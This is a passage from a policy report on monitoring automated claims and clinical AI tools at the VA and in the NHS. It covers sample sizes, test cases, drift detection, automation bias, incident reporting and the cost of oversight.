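| 30 | 55% | 10% |
| 150 | 5% | 2% |

VBA's ordinary quality reviews covered only three claims from its blood pressure project and found no errors. At the 27 percent error rate that OIG later found, a random sample of three claims would contain no errors about 39 percent of the time. The clean result was therefore weak evidence that the project's claims were accurate, even though the three reviews were done properly.

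Finding one error is also much easier than measuring how common errors are. To estimate a 2 percent error rate to within one percentage point, VBA would need to check about 750 decisions. A yearly sample of that size would be reasonable for a large national program, with smaller checks in between to catch sudden problems.

A larger sample won't help if reviewers don't look for the right things, as VBA's checklist for automated survivors' claims showed.

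### Finding a rule that always fails

Random checks can miss or understate errors that are concentrated in one type of claim. Suppose a faulty rule gives the wrong answer on every claim of one type, and that type makes up one claim in 200. A random check of 150 claims has a 47 percent chance of including none of them. If it does include one, the reviewer may record a single mistake and report an error rate below 1 percent, even though the rule is wrong every time it applies.

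Test cases are a better way to find this kind of fault. A tester invents a claim, works out the correct answer by hand and runs the claim through the software. For survivors' benefits, one test could use a veteran with service-connected high blood pressure whose death certificate lists pulmonary hypertension. The software should send that claim to an employee. For burial benefits, a test claim could leave the transport question blank but include a funeral bill that covers transport. Each test would have exposed, with one invented claim, a fault that OIG found by inspecting real claims.

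VBA could run hundreds of these tests automatically whenever it changed a rule, added a medical condition or moved to a new platform. It could also add a permanent test for every fault that inspectors found, so that the same mistake couldn't return unnoticed.

The tester should work from the law and medical guidance, not from the software's written requirements. If the people who misread the new law on transport benefits had also written the test, the software would probably have passed.

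Test cases cover only the situations somebody thought of, so VBA also needs samples of real claims. A stratified sample takes a set number of claims of each type. The VA Office of Inspector General used one in its review of survivors' benefits. Only 1,003 of the 8,488 automated grants involved hypertension as a cause of death. Inspectors sampled 80 of these, whereas a simple random sample of 160 grants would have included about 19.

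If 5 percent of those grants had wrong payments, a sample of 19 would have a 38 percent chance of missing all of them, compared with 2 percent for a sample of 80. The larger sample left inspectors with only 80 claims for the other causes of death, a much larger group, so the estimate for that group was less precise.

ADS covers more than 170 diagnostic codes, so a random sample of 150 claims would contain fewer than one claim per code on average. VBA could check 30 summaries for each new code before wider use, then take extra samples from codes with many corrections or recent rule changes. Thirty summaries are too few to find a rare error, but they would almost certainly reveal a rule that failed on a quarter of a code's claims.

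### Deaths are too rare for quick answers

Sampling can't solve the same problem for suicide. Dent and colleagues found no link between REACH VET and deaths, and they estimate that detecting a 10 percent difference in suicide risk over 12 months would take about 1.4 million patients.

The number is so large because most patients in both groups survive. In the 12-month analysis by Dent and colleagues, there were 841 suicides in 247,481 observations, or 34 per 10,000. A 10 percent reduction would prevent between three and four deaths per 10,000, which chance could easily hide. For a simple comparison of two equal groups, with an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, the size of each group is

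n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Detecting a difference between rates of 0.34% and 0.306% would take about 437,000 patients per group, or about 870,000 in total. Dent and colleagues would need more because they compared four groups, two from before the program began and two from after, which added uncertainty.

VHA flagged about 130,000 different veterans between 2017 and late 2025, or roughly 15,000 a year. If half of the required 1.4 million had to be flagged veterans, counted once each, VHA would need more than 45 years to flag enough of them. Detecting a difference twice as large, 20 percent, would require about a quarter as many people. But VHA still could not tell from a monthly dashboard whether a change to the model had saved lives.

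VHA can track more common events instead. Meerwijk and colleagues used 2021 data with about 2,710 suicide attempts and deaths a month, the great majority of them attempts. Staff can also count completed safety plans, missed appointments and emergency visits, and measure the time between a flag and the first conversation. These measures can show within weeks that outreach has stopped at one hospital or that veterans aren't getting through to a specialist.

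None of these measures can replace deaths in a final judgment. REACH VET was associated with fewer recorded suicide attempts, but not with a detectable fall in suicides. Measures of staff work are even less directly tied to preventing deaths. A rise in completed safety plans would look like progress even if clinicians had rushed them to meet a target.

Using several substitute measures reduces the risk of being misled by one. If recorded suicide attempts fell while emergency visits for self-harm rose, VHA would have good reason to suspect a change in record-keeping. Evaluators would still need to combine data from successive years and publish mortality results every few years.

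To find missed cases, it often makes sense to start with the outcome and work backward. VHA could check whether each veteran who died by suicide had been on a recent list and, if not, how close they came to the threshold. An English practice could look at patients with an emergency admission or a late cancer diagnosis and find any online form they had sent in the preceding weeks. This would reveal urgent forms that staff or software had marked as routine, though it wouldn't prove that faster triage would have helped.

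### Whether people still question the software

Staff action is the layer most likely to appear to be working well when it isn't. REACH VET's 99 percent completion rates, for example, are little evidence of how well clinicians carried out each step. Similarly, when raters accept nearly all evidence summaries, the summaries may be accurate, or checking them may take too long.

Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, tried to measure such changes at two NHS hospital trusts. Their platform monitored two commercial tools for reading chest X-rays. The test was a simulation on old X-rays, 898 at one trust and 564 at the other, and did not affect patients. The hospitals processed the images locally and shared only summary results.

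The platform first looked for unusual images. At the first trust it flagged 78, and about 90 percent had real quality problems, such as poor positioning. It then used a running total, called a CUSUM chart, to check whether each tool had begun to report a finding more or less often than expected.

Suppose a tool normally reports a certain finding on 10 percent of X-rays, and the hospital wants to know if the odds have doubled. Each positive result adds about 0.60 to a running total, and each negative result subtracts about 0.10. The total tends to fall at the normal rate, but at the higher rate it slowly climbs until it crosses a limit and triggers an investigation. Luis and colleagues used this method because it doesn't require a doctor to determine the right answer for every image.

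There were four drift signals across the two tools. Luis and colleagues ran many charts, each with a false-alarm rate set at about 5 percent, so some of the signals may have been due to chance.

Four readers at each trust also accepted or rejected the AI's findings in ten sessions over three months. Agreement stayed level at the first trust. At the second, it rose from about 70 percent at the start to 83 percent by the tenth session, as estimated by the statistical model. The rise could be an early sign of automation bias, or the readers may have learned when to trust the tool. The study had no independent diagnoses to distinguish between the two.

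VBA could separate these explanations by including a few practice claims with known omissions in raters' work. If raters accepted more summaries over time and still caught the planted omissions, their rising trust would be reasonable. If raters began to miss the omissions, VBA would need to change the training, the workload or the tool.

The project also showed how monitoring can fail. The platform kept raw data for only 30 days, and the team tried to extract the second trust's records after they had expired, so Luis and colleagues could report input and output checks for only one site. They left costs and staffing for later research, and several of them work for Newton's Tree, the company that makes the platform. Their results show that this kind of monitoring is technically possible, but not that it prevents harm.

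### Incident reports for generative tools

VA OIG searched VHA's incident reports for AI and found nothing. The planned AI category will help, but managers may still overlook it when they classify an event by what happened to the patient. The patient safety center's AI lead told OIG, "It's very tricky. We don't have the best answer yet."

A separate question on every report would probably work better than another entry in the list of causes. The question could be whether anyone had used an AI tool to prepare the information, with "yes", "no" and "don't know" as answers. A manager could then record a medication error and still note that the error began with a chatbot's summary. If many people answered "don't know", VHA would also learn that its records don't identify AI-written text well enough.

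ONC recommends keeping a log of each use of an AI system. The log should record the software version, date and time, patient, clinician, input and output. If a mark in the patient's record linked to the log, an investigator could recover the original draft and find other notes that clinicians wrote with the same version or prompt. A button that transferred a draft from the chat window to the record could add the mark automatically, so clinicians wouldn't have to remember to do it.

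The log would contain sensitive information, so VHA would need to limit access to it. VHA would also have to keep the entries for well over 30 days, because an omission may cause no harm for months.

Training should use examples that clinicians will recognize. An invented symptom is an obvious AI error, but staff also need to consider AI as a possible cause when a diagnosis disappears from a patient's history or an old treatment plan turns up in a new note. They should report mistakes they catch before any harm occurs, because near misses are usually more common than injuries and can reveal the same faults.

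*AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026) proposes reviews of serious cases, modeled on the meetings in which doctors review deaths and complications. Clinicians, technical staff and others would reconstruct what happened from the audit logs, the model version and the source data, without assigning blame. The reviews would cover near misses as well as harm, and include cases where a clinician used a consumer chatbot that the hospital had not approved. VHA staff might be slow to volunteer those cases because the agency's plan for chatbots includes penalties for misuse.

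The Joint Commission and CHAI also recommend confidential reporting to an independent body that can share lessons between hospitals without naming them. A hospital that sees one strange omission might treat it as bad luck, while a national body could notice the same omission at ten hospitals using the same software. But because reporting would be voluntary, the number of reports couldn't show how often errors happen.

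VHA would still need to check cases that nobody reported. Each month, reviewers could compare a random sample of marked notes with the transcripts or records behind them. They could add notes from popular prompts, and recent summaries for patients who had an allergic reaction or an unexpected admission. If one summary in 50 left out an allergy, a random check of 150 summaries would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one such omission. The random sample would also give VHA an error rate to compare with the number of incident reports. If reports doubled because staff had learned to recognize AI errors, a steady error rate would show that the software itself had not become worse.

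### The cost of checking

This work takes time from people who could be treating patients or deciding claims. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) says that meaningful monitoring is resource-intensive and that most health systems don't yet have the staff or money to do it comprehensively. Some organizations make a clinician, a data scientist and an IT professional jointly responsible for each model. That is sensible for one important tool but hard to repeat for more than a hundred.

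Monitoring can also create needless work. If VHA ran 20 tests a month, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, it would average one false alarm a month. It could set higher alarm thresholds for most tests, but would then find real faults more slowly. Tests for immediate dangers, such as an empty field in the suicide model, should have the most sensitive alarms.

The amount of work depends heavily on the layer being monitored. A computer can check inputs in seconds, and an analyst can measure a risk flag's accuracy from existing records without involving clinicians. Checking claims and clinical notes takes more labor. If a reviewer needed two hours to compare a claim with its full file, 150 checks a month would take 300 hours, or about two full-time employees. That would be a small commitment for a national tool, since VBA completes about 250,000 compensation and pension claims a month.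 VA's shortage of AI specialists is a more serious obstacle, because claims reviewers can't do an analyst's work.

There is less public evidence on what monitoring costs than on how to do it. Keyes and colleagues list effort and cost among the obstacles for health systems with limited resources, and conflicting priorities among those for large organizations. *Human-centered design of an artificial intelligence monitoring system* (Salwei, Davis and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for Vanderbilt, another academic medical center. Large academic hospitals have researchers and data teams that most clinics lack, so their experience may make monitoring look easier than it would be elsewhere.

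The other part of the objection is that oversight causes delay. Paragon Health Institute's *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* warns that badly designed regulation could hold back lifesaving products or add unnecessary costs. But it also argues that some AI faults emerge only after launch, and it proposes targeted, low-cost surveillance then. This is a good argument for shorter prelaunch reviews of low-risk tools, provided that someone checks the tools after launch and can stop them. VBA had less of that protection when it extended ADS to more conditions while OIG's recommendations on accuracy were still open.

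Vendors could pay for some of the monitoring. Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, suggest that policymakers consider requiring vendors to provide it. Joint Commission and CHAI advise hospitals to decide who is responsible for monitoring when they buy a tool, and to use their existing quality and safety teams where possible. A vendor can check one product across many hospitals more cheaply than each hospital could alone. But vendors also have a commercial reason to play down faults, so buyers would need access to the underlying results and a small sample of their own.

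In its advice on AI, ONC tells small organizations to "Wait for better evidence". That is reasonable for a clinic that can choose whether to buy a tool, but less useful to an English general practice whose patients will get My NHS GP through the national app. A practice with a few doctors can't measure how often the software misses a rare emergency, because it may see only one or two such cases a year. NHS England or its successor could pool forms and hospital records from many practices and run the analysis centrally. Each practice would then report problems and check how quickly its own staff respond.
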